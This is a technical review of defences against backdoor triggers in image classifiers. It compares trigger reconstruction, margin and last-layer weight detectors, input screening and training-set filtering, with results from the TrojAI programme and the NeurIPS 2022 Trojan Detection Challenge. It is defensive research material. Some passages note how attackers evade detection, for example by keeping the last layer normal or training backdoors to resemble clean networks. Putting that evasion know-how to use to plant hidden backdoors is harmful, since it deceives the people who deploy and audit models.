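At layer 5, CEPA detected both a patch trigger and a perturbation trigger with the same search. At layer 13, it missed the chessboard trigger completely, and the clean model was just above the threshold on one measure. Li and colleagues suggest testing several layers and flagging the model if any index reaches 2, but applying that rule to these two layers would flag the clean model. The experiment also used only one model per trigger, which is too few to estimate a detection rate.

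FeatureRE was most accurate at the last convolutional layer, averaging 94.8%, compared with 86.5% at the ninth. That comparison included patches but no added patterns, so a late layer may work well for some triggers but hide others.

CEPA is slow. It took about two hours on one CIFAR-10 model, six times as long as training the model. On a model with 100 classes, it took about 40 hours, even with only two images per class.

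### What does each method return?

Neural Cleanse returns a mask and a pattern that a person can view directly. The newer methods return less familiar objects:

| Method | What it returns | What a person can view |
|---|---|---|
| FeatureRE | a network that applies the trigger, and a set of feature values | pictures before and after |
| UNICORN | a mask and pattern in a learned space, and two networks that convert to and from it | pictures before and after |
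| BTI-DBF | a network that applies the trigger | pictures before and after |
| CEPA | a change for each clean picture, and one shared shift in the features | each change, and their average |

The feature values and shifts have no visible meaning. Subtracting a picture x from the generator network's output G(x) shows how the network changed that picture, but it may change the next one differently.

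The changes CEPA finds are specific to the pictures used in its search. To apply the trigger to a new picture, the defender has to search again for a change that shifts that picture's features by μ. These new changes worked on 91% of pictures for the patch model, 93% for the chessboard model and 81% for the warp model.

For the patch model, the average of CEPA's changes was in the right place but didn't look like the patch. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because even perfect changes would average to m(u − x̄), where x̄ is the average photograph, so the patch's colours would be wrong until the defender added x̄ back. But the individual pictures also looked different from the attacker's, so the reconstruction itself was inexact. It would help a defender find the patch in photographs by its position but not its colours.

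A defender could compare a pixel's values before and after the trigger is applied, across many pictures, to see whether a trigger reconstructed by any of the four methods behaves like a perturbation or a patch. But a reconstructed perturbation would not prove that the attacker used one, because the conditions on the features don't force the search to change pixels the way the attacker did.

### The price of a freer search

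Allowing more kinds of change can never lower the best success rate available to a search, on a clean model or a backdoored one. If the set S⁺ contains every change in S and some others, then:

highest ASR in S⁺ ≥ highest ASR in S

In a backdoored model, S may already contain a trigger that works on 95% of images, which leaves little room for improvement. In a clean model, a freer search might raise the best rate from 30% to 85%, and a detector with a cutoff of 80% would then raise a false alarm. Natural triggers already cause false alarms when the search is limited to fixed patches, and a freer search can find more of these triggers.

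In the extreme case, the search finds a separate change for each picture. Any ordinary classifier has adversarial examples, so this search could succeed on nearly 100% of pictures even if the model is clean. Its success rate would then be no evidence of a backdoor, and the detector would depend entirely on its conditions on the features.

In FeatureRE's own tests, with a limit of 0.05 on how far a triggered picture could be from the original, the method missed two of 20 backdoored models and flagged no clean ones. Raising the limit to 0.35 caught all 20 backdoored models but also flagged three of the 20 clean ones.

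A less constrained search can also reconstruct the attacker's trigger less accurately. When *UNICORN* raised the limit on the mask from 10% to 20% of the space, the similarity between the features of the real and reconstructed triggers fell from 0.88 to 0.80 for a patch and from 0.72 to 0.59 for a filter. Tightening the limit to 1% reduced the patch's similarity even more, to 0.46.

Conditions on the features can compensate for some of this freedom. UNICORN's triggers for one network design worked on an average of 94.3% of new pictures with the term D and 64.6% without it. But adding D to Neural Cleanse raised its success against a filter trigger only from 63.6% to 70.4%. The search evidently needs both the freedom to express the trigger and a condition that leads it to the backdoor.

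Xu, Liu and colleagues compared these methods on three network designs, using CIFAR-10. Each row of the table covers 60 models, and the BTI-DBF results are for the corrected version of that method.

| Models flagged | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 |
| Patch | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 |
| Blend | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 |
| Warp | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 |
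| Different for each picture | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 |

The re-test supported the claim that freer methods detect more unusual triggers, but not the claim that they handle simple ones equally well. Neural Cleanse found more patches and blends than any of them and raised no false alarms, while UNICORN flagged a third of the clean models. UNICORN's paper reported one false alarm in 20, and the re-test found six on the same network design. That difference alone could be chance, but the re-test also found six and eight false alarms on the other two designs.

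Xu, Liu and colleagues think that patches and blends leave weaker traces in the late features, while the penalties in newer methods favour strong ones. With their corrected mask, the features outside it still classified clean pictures well in the patch and blend models, with losses of 0.26 and 0.20, but the losses in the other three kinds of model were between 2.25 and 2.80. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the masks in those three left out at most 13% of the features, and a network with so few features would have a loss near 2.3 anyway.

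None of the 360 models had a fixed added pattern. The favourable results on perturbation triggers come from the papers that introduced the methods: ten SIG models for FeatureRE, 11 for UNICORN and one chessboard trigger for CEPA. The method with the strongest case for recovering both kinds therefore lacks an independent test on perturbation triggers.

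## Can either kind be detected without reconstructing it?

A backdoor leaves traces in the model's class scores and weights, in the images that activate the backdoor, and in the training data. Someone who has only the trained model can check the scores and weights. Someone who runs the model can also screen incoming images, and someone who has the training set can search it for altered images.

### Scores that are too high

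A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores to probabilities. The margin of a class is its score minus the highest score of any other class. If a picture scores 12 for "bird" and 5 for the next-best class, the margin for "bird" is 7. The detector in *MM-BD* looks for the picture with the largest margin for each class c:

maximum margin of c = max over x of [g_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of g_k(x)]

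Here g_c(x) is the score of class c for picture x, which can be any array of pixel values between 0 and 1. The search starts from 30 random noise images, adjusts the pixels of each step by step to raise the margin, and keeps the largest margin. It uses no clean images, no source class and no formula for the trigger. The resulting picture need not contain the attacker's trigger or show anything recognizable.

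Probabilities would be less useful, because the search can bring almost any class close to 100%. With ten classes, margins of 10 and 30 both give a probability above 99.9%.

The target class should have an unusually large margin because the trigger is the same in every altered training image, while images of birds, for example, vary in species, pose and lighting. The network overfits to the repeated pattern, which raises the target's score and lowers the other classes' scores.

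*MM-BD* illustrates this with a linear classifier, whose score for class c is the weighted sum w_c·x. Suppose that training makes the correct class win by at least τ on every training image. For a clean image x from source class s, and for the same image with an added pattern v and the target label t, this means:

w_s·x − w_t·x ≥ τ

w_t·(x + v) − w_s·(x + v) ≥ τ

Adding the two lines gives (w_t − w_s)·v ≥ 2τ, so the pattern alone puts the target ahead of the source by at least twice the margin that training guarantees for an ordinary image. This doesn't prove that the target has the largest margin, since a clean class could exceed its own guarantee by more. For a patch, the same steps give a lower bound of 2τ for the change m(u − x). That change depends on the image x, so the bound doesn't apply to the patch alone.

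To decide whether the largest margin is abnormal, the defender fits a gamma distribution to the margins of all the other classes and calculates a p-value, much as in the 2019 search for added patterns. With ten classes, the defender flags the model at the 5% level if the largest margin exceeds about 99.4% of the fitted distribution, a threshold that is hard to estimate accurately from only nine margins.

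The main experiments in *MM-BD* covered 210 backdoored models on four datasets. The triggers were an added chessboard pattern, a one-pixel perturbation, two kinds of patch and a blended noise patch. Neural Cleanse detected the patches well but missed the one-pixel perturbation. The 2019 search for added patterns detected the chessboard and the one-pixel perturbation but was generally ineffective against the patches and the blend. *MM-BD* reports high accuracy for its own method across these triggers. It used the same 5% level for that method throughout, but chose the best threshold for each rival method.

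The method can also raise false alarms. A clean class may have a large margin if all its pictures share one distinctive feature, or if some classes have far more training examples than others. An attack that uses few altered images may leave a weaker signal. In a small demonstration with three classes of 500 points each, the target's margin stood out less with ten altered points than with 100, though the attack with ten still succeeded 92% of the time.

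### Traces in the last layer

A much faster approach is to read the weights without running the model. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, examine only the last layer, which computes the score of each class from the features f(x):

score of class i = w_i·f(x) + b_i

Each training step on a triggered image with the target label increases the target class's weights on the features the image activates. It also increases the class's bias, b_t, a constant added to its score for every image. An earlier detector therefore looked for the class with the highest average weight. However, Yu and colleagues found a model with a blended trigger in which the target's weights were not noticeably higher and only its bias stood out.

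DFBScanner calculates up to 62 indicators for each class, including the average weight, the length of the weight vector, the bias, and how much the weights differ from those of other classes. It averages the indicators into one score per class, then uses cosine similarity to compare the list of scores with the average list from clean models. For example, if clean models with three classes average (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) and the suspect model has (0.2, 0.2, 0.9), the similarity is 0.80, where 1 would mean identical proportions. If the similarity is below a threshold, the defender flags the model and names the class with the highest score as the target.

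The table compares the two methods on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks of several kinds. The MM-BD times were measured on a GPU and the DFBScanner times on a CPU.

| Dataset | MM-BD: detected / false alarms | MM-BD: time | DFBScanner: detected / false alarms | DFBScanner: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60% / 23% | 2 s | 100% / 0% | 1.2 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% / 29% | 16 s | 88% / 2% | 1.1 ms |
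| Traffic signs | 41% / 18% | 66 s | 99% / 0% | 1.0 ms |
| TinyImageNet | 34% / 16% | 30 min | 98% / 2% | 1.1 ms |

Overall, DFBScanner detected 97.2% of the backdoored models and flagged 0.95% of the clean ones. On a larger collection of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, it again detected 97.2% of the backdoored models but flagged 4.2% of the clean ones.

MM-BD did far worse here than in its own paper, even though Yu and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each combination of network and dataset to help it. They suggest that the original experiments used too few kinds of network. Their tests also included more complex attacks, but those can't explain everything, because MM-BD missed many ordinary patches too. This table shows how many models with patch triggers each method detected, using eight different patches:

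| Network | CIFAR-10: MM-BD | CIFAR-10: DFBScanner | Traffic signs: MM-BD | Traffic signs: DFBScanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 28 of 32 | 32 of 32 | 17 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Small convolutional network | 14 of 32 | 8 of 32 | 34 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| GoogLeNet | 2 of 32 | 32 of 32 | 7 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| ResNet-18 | 8 of 32 | 32 of 32 | 31 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 15 of 32 | 31 of 32 | 38 of 40 | 37 of 40 |

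MM-BD's performance evidently depends heavily on the kind of network. DFBScanner had trouble with only one network, the small one on CIFAR-10, which has two layers after the features. Yu and colleagues think the trace is spread over both layers. They don't report separate results for added patterns, so their high overall detection rate is weak evidence that DFBScanner detects perturbation triggers.

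To choose DFBScanner's indicators and thresholds, Yu and colleagues trained another 160 clean and 864 backdoored models with the same networks, datasets and attacks. Most defenders don't have such reference models. Yu and colleagues also tested DFBScanner without them, by looking for outliers in a group of models of the same type. With three backdoored models in each group, it found 51 of 54 backdoored models and flagged none of the 382 clean ones. A model-sharing site could do this, but a recipient with a single model has no group to compare it with. An attacker who knows about the check can also keep the last layer looking normal. In their tests, this reduced detection to 12% or less, though it made the attacks somewhat less successful.

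### Locating the region behind a prediction

A defender can screen incoming pictures for a patch trigger by looking for the region that decides the prediction. SentiNet, a method from 2018, cuts out the region that contributed most to the prediction and pastes it onto clean pictures. If the predictions for most of those pictures change to the same class, the region probably contains a trigger.

Cutting out a region and pasting it elsewhere suits a patch because the cut-out contains the whole patch. If a perturbation covers the whole picture, a smaller cut-out contains only part of it. For a chessboard pattern, a piece covering 5% of the picture transfers only about 5% of the trigger's effect, assuming the effects of the pixels add up. A perturbation confined to a few pixels can be cut out, but the cut-out also contains the photograph underneath.

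Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, also look for a region, but they remove it instead of copying it. Their method, TRIM, needs only the model's predicted labels and works on one picture at a time:

1. Divide the picture into regions with a general-purpose segmentation model.
2. Discard any region that covers more than 25% of the picture, because it is probably the main object or the background.
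3. Fill in one of the remaining regions to match its surroundings, and ask the classifier for a new prediction.
4. Mark the region as suspicious if the prediction changes, then restore it and try the next one.
5. Fill in all the suspicious regions of the original picture together, and use the classifier's prediction for the result.

TRIM also stores the regions it has tested, so it can skip step 3 when a similar one appears. After 1,000 pictures, it had to fill in only 10% of the regions in CIFAR-10 pictures and 28% in pictures from ten ImageNet classes.

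These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 before and after cleaning:

| Trigger | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, 3 by 3 pixels | 97.2% | 3.3% |
| Patch, 7 by 7 pixels | 99.0% | 0.6% |
| Blended | 100% | 6.1% |
| Two separate triggers | 91.6% | 3.5% |
| Pattern split over several places | 88.2% | 2.0% |
| Different for each picture | 98.1% | 16.3% |

The larger patch was evidently no harder to remove than the small one. The blended trigger is weaker evidence about whether a trigger's form matters. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy list it among the triggers of three by three pixels, so it was probably a small translucent patch. None of their tests clearly involved a faint pattern added to the whole picture. Step 2 would discard the largest regions of such a pattern, and filling in a small region would leave the rest. The split pattern shows that removing part of a trigger can be enough,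 but each part of that trigger had a definite location.

Cleaning can lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, since filling in part of the object can change the prediction. Across five attacks with small triggers, average clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.6% to 76.8% on the ImageNet classes. The memory can make this worse if it wrongly matches harmless regions to triggers. In one experiment, lowering the similarity required for a match from 0.95 to 0.80 reduced clean accuracy from 73.1% to 24.9%. Filling in regions took about four milliseconds per picture on CIFAR-10 and about seven seconds on the ImageNet classes, where the method used an image generator.

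A screening method can flag a triggered input without locating the trigger. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) describes STRIP, which mixes the incoming picture with various clean pictures and checks whether the prediction stays unusually constant. An equal mix halves the strength of an added pattern and makes a patch half transparent. Either trigger can still work if the network responds to a weakened version, so STRIP's success depends less on the trigger's form than on how strong the trigger must be for the network to respond.

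### Cleaning the whole picture

A defender can also alter every incoming picture enough to break a trigger, without checking whether there is one. Random noise tends to hide a faint perturbation before it hides a patch. Suppose that the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of σ to every value. The best possible test for a known pattern v multiplies each value in the picture by the corresponding value of v and adds up the products. The pattern contributes ‖v‖² to this sum, and the noise makes it vary with a standard deviation of σ‖v‖, so the pattern stands out by

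‖v‖ / σ

standard deviations, where ‖v‖ is its l2 size. With σ = 0.1, the chessboard of size 0.20 stands out by 2 standard deviations. A white patch of five by five pixels on a grey picture, with a size of 4.33, stands out by 43. A network isn't an ideal test, so the chessboard would probably do worse than this. But the calculation depends only on the size of the change, and a strong perturbation would survive as well as a patch of the same l2 size.

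A defender can add noise or blur to a picture, then use an image generator to rebuild a natural-looking version. The generator has learned what photographs look like, so it may remove a faint chessboard pattern but keep a patch that resembles an object.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared TRIM with two methods that change the whole picture. ShrinkPad shrinks the picture and pads it back to its original size, which moves a patch away from where the network learned it. ZIP rebuilds the picture with a generator. These are the attack success rates that remained:

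| Pictures and trigger | ShrinkPad | ZIP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch of 3 by 3 pixels | 7.4% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10, patch of 7 by 7 pixels | 9.4% | 39.1% |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| ImageNet classes, patch | 8.4% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet classes, blended | 19.5% | 88.1% |

The larger patch survived ZIP much more often than the small one, as expected if the generator treats it as part of the scene. Neither form is consistently easier to remove, since blended triggers were slightly easier than patches on CIFAR-10 but much harder on the larger photographs. ShrinkPad worked against the CIFAR-10 blend, but it reduced clean accuracy from 91.0% to 41.7%.

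### Finding the altered training images

A defender with the training data can train a network on it and compare the network's features for images that share a label. Because the network relies on the trigger to label the altered images, their features may form a separate group. Activation clustering (2018) reduces the features to a few dimensions and checks whether the images with a given label fall into two clusters.

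Spectral signatures, from the same year, finds the direction in which the features of a class vary most and removes the images that lie furthest from the average along it. It works best if the altered images are numerous or very different. If a fraction ε of the images is shifted by a distance Δ, the shift adds this much variance along its direction:

ε(1 − ε)Δ²

Suppose that ordinary features have a variance of 1 in every direction and that the trigger shifts them by 5 in one direction. If 5% of the images are altered, the variance along that direction rises from 1 to 2.2, and the direction is easy to find. If 1% are altered, it rises only to about 1.25, and ordinary differences, such as whether a bird is flying or on the ground, could easily produce more variance than that. Faint perturbations often need more altered images than patches do, which would make them easier to find this way.

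Abbasi and colleagues describe both kinds of filter as effective against many patch attacks with false labels. Tajalli and colleagues measured how clearly the altered images separate for ten attacks on four datasets. Their main measure is the silhouette score, which compares an image's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. It is close to 1 when the clean and altered images form distinct groups and close to 0 when they overlap. These are the scores for a ResNet-18 network with 5% of all training images altered:

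| Dataset | Patch | Blend | Fewer brightness levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Imagenette | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.61 |

The blend usually separated somewhat less clearly than the patch, and did so on all four datasets when only 0.3% of the images were altered. Faintness doesn't explain this, because the blend was the larger change on CIFAR-10, with an l2 size of 4.9 compared with 2.8 for the patch. The trigger that reduces the number of brightness levels had a size of 0.5 and changed no value by more than about 0.02, yet it separated at least about as clearly as the patch.

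The blend's low silhouette score on Imagenette also calls for caution, because the silhouette scores come from a two-dimensional map of the features, which can distort distances. A second measure, which compares the groups along the directions that best separate them, gave 1.60 for that blend and 1.78 for the patch, a much smaller difference. On a vision transformer, the blend had the higher silhouette score, 0.43 against 0.26 for the patch.

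These results show that a very small change to the pixels can cause a large change in the features, but none of them comes from a simple fixed pattern added to the image, such as a chessboard. A defender who suspects an added pattern can also use the reconstruct-and-subtract test to clean the training set.

### Is an invisible trigger also hard to find elsewhere?

Tajalli and colleagues compared traces in the pixels, the features and the network's internal channels. Each channel responds to a particular visual pattern. They ranked 76 combinations of attack, dataset and share of altered images by the size of each trace, then used rank correlation to measure how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

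| Traces compared | Average rank correlation within a dataset |
|---|---|
| Different measures of the pixels | 0.69 |
| Pixels and features | −0.09 |
| Pixels and channels | −0.28 |
| Features and channels | 0.42 |

A trigger that barely changes the pixels is therefore no less likely to leave a large trace inside the network, and slightly more likely to leave one in the channels. The trigger with fewer brightness levels left the smallest pixel trace of the ten attacks, but on CIFAR-10 it changed the most affected channel by 8.5, compared with 3.9 for the patch and 3.1 for the blend. No attack had the smallest trace in all three places.

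The correlations come from attacks designed to hide in different places, so they don't show that making one trigger fainter would enlarge its other traces. Some small traces also came from attacks that had mostly failed, but excluding attacks with a success rate below 60% did not change which attack had the smallest trace in each place.

A defender can't necessarily find a large trace, either. The channel changes of 8.5 and 3.9 come from comparing the same pictures with and without the trigger, and the defender doesn't have the trigger. Another measure uses only the weights to estimate how strongly a channel can affect later layers. On CIFAR-10, its highest value was 6.6 for the patch model, 6.5 for the blend model and 6.1 for a clean model. On CIFAR-100, the clean model's highest value was above those of both backdoored models.

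### Repair without a trigger

A margin, an indicator score or a list of suspicious images doesn't show the defender what the trigger looks like. TRIM does show the region it removed, but only after a triggered picture arrives. A defender using MM-BD or DFBScanner can't search photographs for the trigger, check whether a flagged class merely has a distinctive natural feature, or use the trigger to retrain the model.

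Some repairs don't need one. A defender with the training set can delete the suspicious images and train again. For a finished model, *MM-BD* puts an upper limit on every neuron's activation, because a backdoor tends to make some neurons respond unusually strongly. If a neuron reaches 4 on clean pictures and 9 on triggered ones, a limit of 4 removes the excess without affecting the clean pictures. The defender chooses the limits by minimising this loss on a few clean images:

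loss = average of (limited score − original score)² + λ × (total size of the limits)

The average covers every image and every class. The first term keeps the scores for clean images the same, and the second lowers the limits. The defender adjusts λ so that accuracy on the clean images stays above a set level, such as 95%. The original weights don't change. This repair came second in the first IEEE Trojan Removal Competition, and *MM-BD* describes it as working against most kinds of trigger. DFBScanner has no repair method yet. Yu and colleagues suggest using the abnormal weights to estimate the direction in which the trigger shifts the features, then suppressing activity in that direction.

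## How well did reconstruction do in independent tests?

Researchers who propose a detector usually train the models they test it on, so they know which triggers to expect. In TrojAI, the US programme, a test team from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other organisations built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Separate research teams wrote software to identify the backdoored ones. Only some of the models worked with images, and the rest handled text, malware and other material.

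### How a TrojAI round worked

Reese and colleagues describe a series of rounds, each with three sets of models. NIST published the first set with labels showing which models had backdoors, so that teams could develop their detectors. It kept the second set secret and ran the teams' software on it using machines with no internet connection. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they could raise their scores by trial and error without improving their detectors on other models. NIST kept a third set to check for this.

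The early rounds used artificial traffic signs pasted onto photographs of roads:

| Round | Labelled models | Secret test models | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | Polygons in a single colour |
| August 2020 | 1,104 | 144 | Polygons or photo filters |
| December 2020 | 1,008 | 288 | Polygons or photo filters |
| February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | Several triggers at once, some with conditions |
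| September 2022 | 288 | 216 | Patches |

The polygons were patch triggers because they replaced part of the sign. Each had 3 to 12 sides and a random colour. According to NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, the first round's polygons covered about 6% or about 20% of the sign, give or take four percentage points. Neither the size of the polygon nor the share of altered training images had a clear effect on how hard the backdoor was to detect.

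NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* lists five photo filters, which changed the whole picture, for example by giving it a sepia tone. The backdoor could now have one, two, or all classes as its source. To suppress collateral damage to the other classes, the test team often also put the trigger on correctly labeled images from those classes. As a result, there is less for a search that pools all the classes to detect.

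The next round, NIST's *image-classification-dec2020*, had the same triggers but added adversarial training, in which a network also learns from images altered to fool it. This should make natural triggers rarer. TrojAI (2020) announced in *Round4 Is Now Live* that the fourth round had several triggers and conditions on when they work, but did not specify the types of trigger. Reese and colleagues describe, for example, a polygon that works only in one part of the picture or only when it is red.

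Two other rounds used object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object in a picture. Reese and colleagues describe polygon triggers for these too, some of them textured to make reconstruction harder.

### The two scores

For each model, a detector returned a probability p that it had a backdoor. NIST first scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, the average of this loss over all the test models:

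loss = −log p for a backdoored model, and −log(1 − p) for a clean one

A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.693. An answer of 0.9 scores 0.105 when the model has a backdoor and 2.30 when it doesn't. The target in the first round was 0.3465, half the score for always answering 0.5. A detector could reach it by giving the right answer a probability of 0.71 every time.

*TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (TrojAI, 2020) lists four teams that met this target on the test set. Two of them met it again on the third set, with best scores of 0.22 and 0.28. The other two scored 0.40 and 0.41, with margins of error of about 0.12 and 0.13, so they may have missed the target by chance.

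Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to improve the cross-entropy, for example by never answering exactly 0 or 1. NIST therefore switched its main score to the AUROC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the models. A detector can score well even if its probabilities are badly off.

### How did the reconstruction teams score?

Reese and colleagues give both scores for three teams, from Purdue University, SRI International (a research institute), and Indiana University. Purdue's team included the developers of K-Arm. Each entry shows the AUROC (higher is better), then the cross-entropy (lower is better).

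| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 / 0.30 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 0.91 / 0.34 | 0.88 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 6.19 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 / 0.32 | 0.91 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 1.54 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 / 0.32 | 0.93 / 0.34 | 0.61 / 1.35 |
| August 2022, object detection | 0.96 / 0.17 | – | – |
| September 2022 | – | 0.86 / 0.48 | – |
| February 2023, object detection | 0.93 / 0.28 | – | – |

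Indiana's 6.19 is far worse than guessing, although its AUROC of 0.71 is better than chance. An average that high means the detector gave the right answer a probability below about 0.2% for at least some models.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.91 can still miss many backdoored models once a recipient picks a threshold. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that flags 5% of clean models would catch about 60% of backdoored ones at an AUROC of 0.91 and about 80% at 0.96.

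The small differences between Purdue's scores probably mean little. With 100 test models, half of them backdoored, the 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.91 is roughly 0.85 to 0.97. NIST also reports that, because of a software bug, two first-round test models labeled as backdoored had no trigger, so even a perfect detector would have scored only about 0.98.

The rounds with two kinds of trigger also don't show how well a method did on each kind, because the AUROC is an average over the backdoored models. If half of them had polygons and half had filters, a score of 0.91 could mean 1.00 for polygons and 0.82 for filters, or the reverse. The clearest results for patches are therefore Purdue's 0.91 in June 2020 and SRI's 0.86 in September 2022. SRI's score may be lower because there were fewer labelled models, but the networks had also changed.

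Reese and colleagues say that reconstruction worked acceptably in more than half of the TrojAI datasets, but they don't say what counts as acceptable. Their results cover 17 rounds, including all seven with images. One round was on malicious network traffic, and its only score is 0.71. Two others used game-playing agents, and SRI scored 1.00 in them, apparently with a method that doesn't explicitly reconstruct a trigger. The "more than half" figure is a rough guide to how widely reconstruction applies, and it isn't a detection rate for patch triggers.

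### False alarms and other limits

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Many of the "triggers" that teams found only exploited mistakes the model already made. The test team therefore tried to build very accurate models, and the research teams had to add their own filters.

Purdue's filter, Ex-Ray, checks whether a reconstructed trigger merely reproduces the normal difference between two classes. It first finds the smallest set of neurons whose values, when swapped between pictures of the two classes, also swap the model's predictions. It then does the same for source pictures with and without the trigger. If the two sets of neurons mostly overlap, Ex-Ray classifies the trigger as natural. Reese and colleagues report that this improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of ABS by 17% to 41%.

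Ex-Ray could wrongly dismiss a planted trigger that looks like ordinary image content. Reese and colleagues list such triggers among the limits of reconstruction, along with groups of triggers that share a target class. Finding one trigger in such a group may be enough to flag the model, but a repair based on it may leave the others working, as happened with the nine white squares in the Neural Cleanse experiments.

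The search also takes time and careful tuning. In the first object-detection round, a detector was allowed ten minutes per model, but several existing methods, including Neural Cleanse and ABS, took 50 hours on average. Purdue's ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds. It considers only the most promising pairs of classes, gradually narrows its search to the boxes that respond most, and allows only polygon-shaped triggers.

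Even so, ODSCAN often couldn't reconstruct a trigger that worked on more than 50% to 70% of images. Some patches also work more than half the time on object detectors without a backdoor, so the success rate alone couldn't distinguish them from backdoored ones. ODSCAN therefore also uses the model's confidence in each bounding box.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The organisers of a competition at NeurIPS 2022 also asked teams to reconstruct triggers. They trained the networks on handwritten digits, traffic signs and two sets of small photographs (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023, *The Trojan Detection Challenge*). Half the backdoors in the detection task used a patch of random black and white pixels, and the other half blended random noise into the whole picture. Each trigger was meant to work on images from every class except the target. The organisers also trained the backdoored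 networks to resemble clean ones and to ignore incorrect triggers.

Teams received labelled networks for each task and were then tested on different ones. The trigger-location task used only patch triggers. Its score was the intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and real masks share divided by the area that at least one of them covers.

| Task | Score | Winner | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
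| Tell backdoored networks from clean ones | AUROC | 99.98% | 73.7% |
| Name the target class | accuracy | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Locate the patch | IoU | 28.4% | 6.6% |

Suppose the real patch is a six-by-six-pixel square and the prediction is the same square, two pixels too low and two pixels too far right. The two squares share 16 pixels and together cover 56, so the IoU is 28.6%. The winner's average was about the same, though some of its predictions were much better than others. The IoU ignores colour, so the competition didn't test whether anyone had reconstructed the pattern inside the patch.

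A reconstruction that works but doesn't match the attacker's patch would score badly. Mazeika and colleagues think this was less of a problem here, because they had trained the networks to ignore incorrect triggers.

The winning team, Exness, achieved its near-perfect detection score with a model trained to recognise backdoored networks from simple statistics of each layer's weights. Exness also used reconstruction as part of its approach, but the score doesn't measure how well reconstruction works. The best evidence for reconstruction comes from a Purdue and Rutgers team, which combined K-Arm with the pixel-by-pixel search by Tao and colleagues. The team came second in the other two tasks, naming the target class for 96.2% of networks and locating the patch with an IoU of 28.1%.

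In a final round, the organisers used a competitor's method to make backdoors that were harder for existing detectors to find. Neural Cleanse's AUROC fell to 60.3%, but two teams still reached 100%, one of them with a classifier that analysed the weights directly.

Reese and colleagues, by contrast, call reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, especially for larger models. How the models were made may explain part of the difference. They found that weight analysis works well when the attacker has fine-tuned an existing network, as in the 2022 competition, and that reconstruction works better on networks trained from scratch, which TrojAI used whenever it could.

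### Comparing these scores with the authors' own

Neural Cleanse located patches much less accurately in the independent competition than in Guo and colleagues' tests. It scored an IoU of 6.6% in the competition, while the average F1 scores that Guo and colleagues reported correspond to an IoU of roughly 29% for Neural Cleanse and 47% for TABOR. But the tests differed considerably. Guo and colleagues put their triggers in the corners, whereas the competition's patches could be anywhere and its backdoors were designed to be hard to find.

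Detection scores that researchers report themselves can be close to those from independent tests. Purdue's team reports an average accuracy of 94% for ODSCAN on 594 models from the two object-detection rounds, and its AUROC in the second of these rounds was 0.926. *TAD* (2021), another reconstruction method for patches and filters, reports an AUROC of 0.91 on the public TrojAI models, the same as Purdue's score on the secret models in the first two rounds.

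But NIST gave the TrojAI teams up to about 1,100 labelled models built in the same way as the test models, so they could learn which cutoffs worked. Most recipients of a model don't have this help. SRI's TopoTrigger, for example, reconstructs several compact triggers for a model, then passes their shape, colour and success rate to a network trained on labelled models. Its accuracy rose by about 10% with each tenfold increase in training models. The AUROC of such a system therefore depends on both the reconstruction and the trained classifier.

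The teams also knew which family of triggers to expect. ODSCAN could restrict its search to polygons because the test team used polygons. Popovic and colleagues had a similar advantage when they ran DeBackdoor on the 2022 competition's networks, because they knew the triggers were patches and blends.

A team testing on its own models can choose a threshold after seeing the answers, which secret test models prevent. The AUROC may not show how difficult it would have been to choose a threshold without those answers. Reese and colleagues also quote FeatureRE's 93% accuracy and UNICORN's 95.6% success rate, but these come from the original papers' experiments and aren't TrojAI scores.

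### No equivalent test for added patterns

No independent test isolates perturbation triggers the way the June 2020 round isolates stamped polygons. A search for added patterns might detect some of TrojAI's filters or the 2022 competition's blends, but neither test includes a group of models whose trigger is a fixed pattern v.

The two reconstruction methods that failed on the added wave in *BaDExpert* don't search for added patterns. The 2019 search by Xiang and colleagues does, but its high detection rates are for models they trained themselves, with triggers their formula describes exactly.
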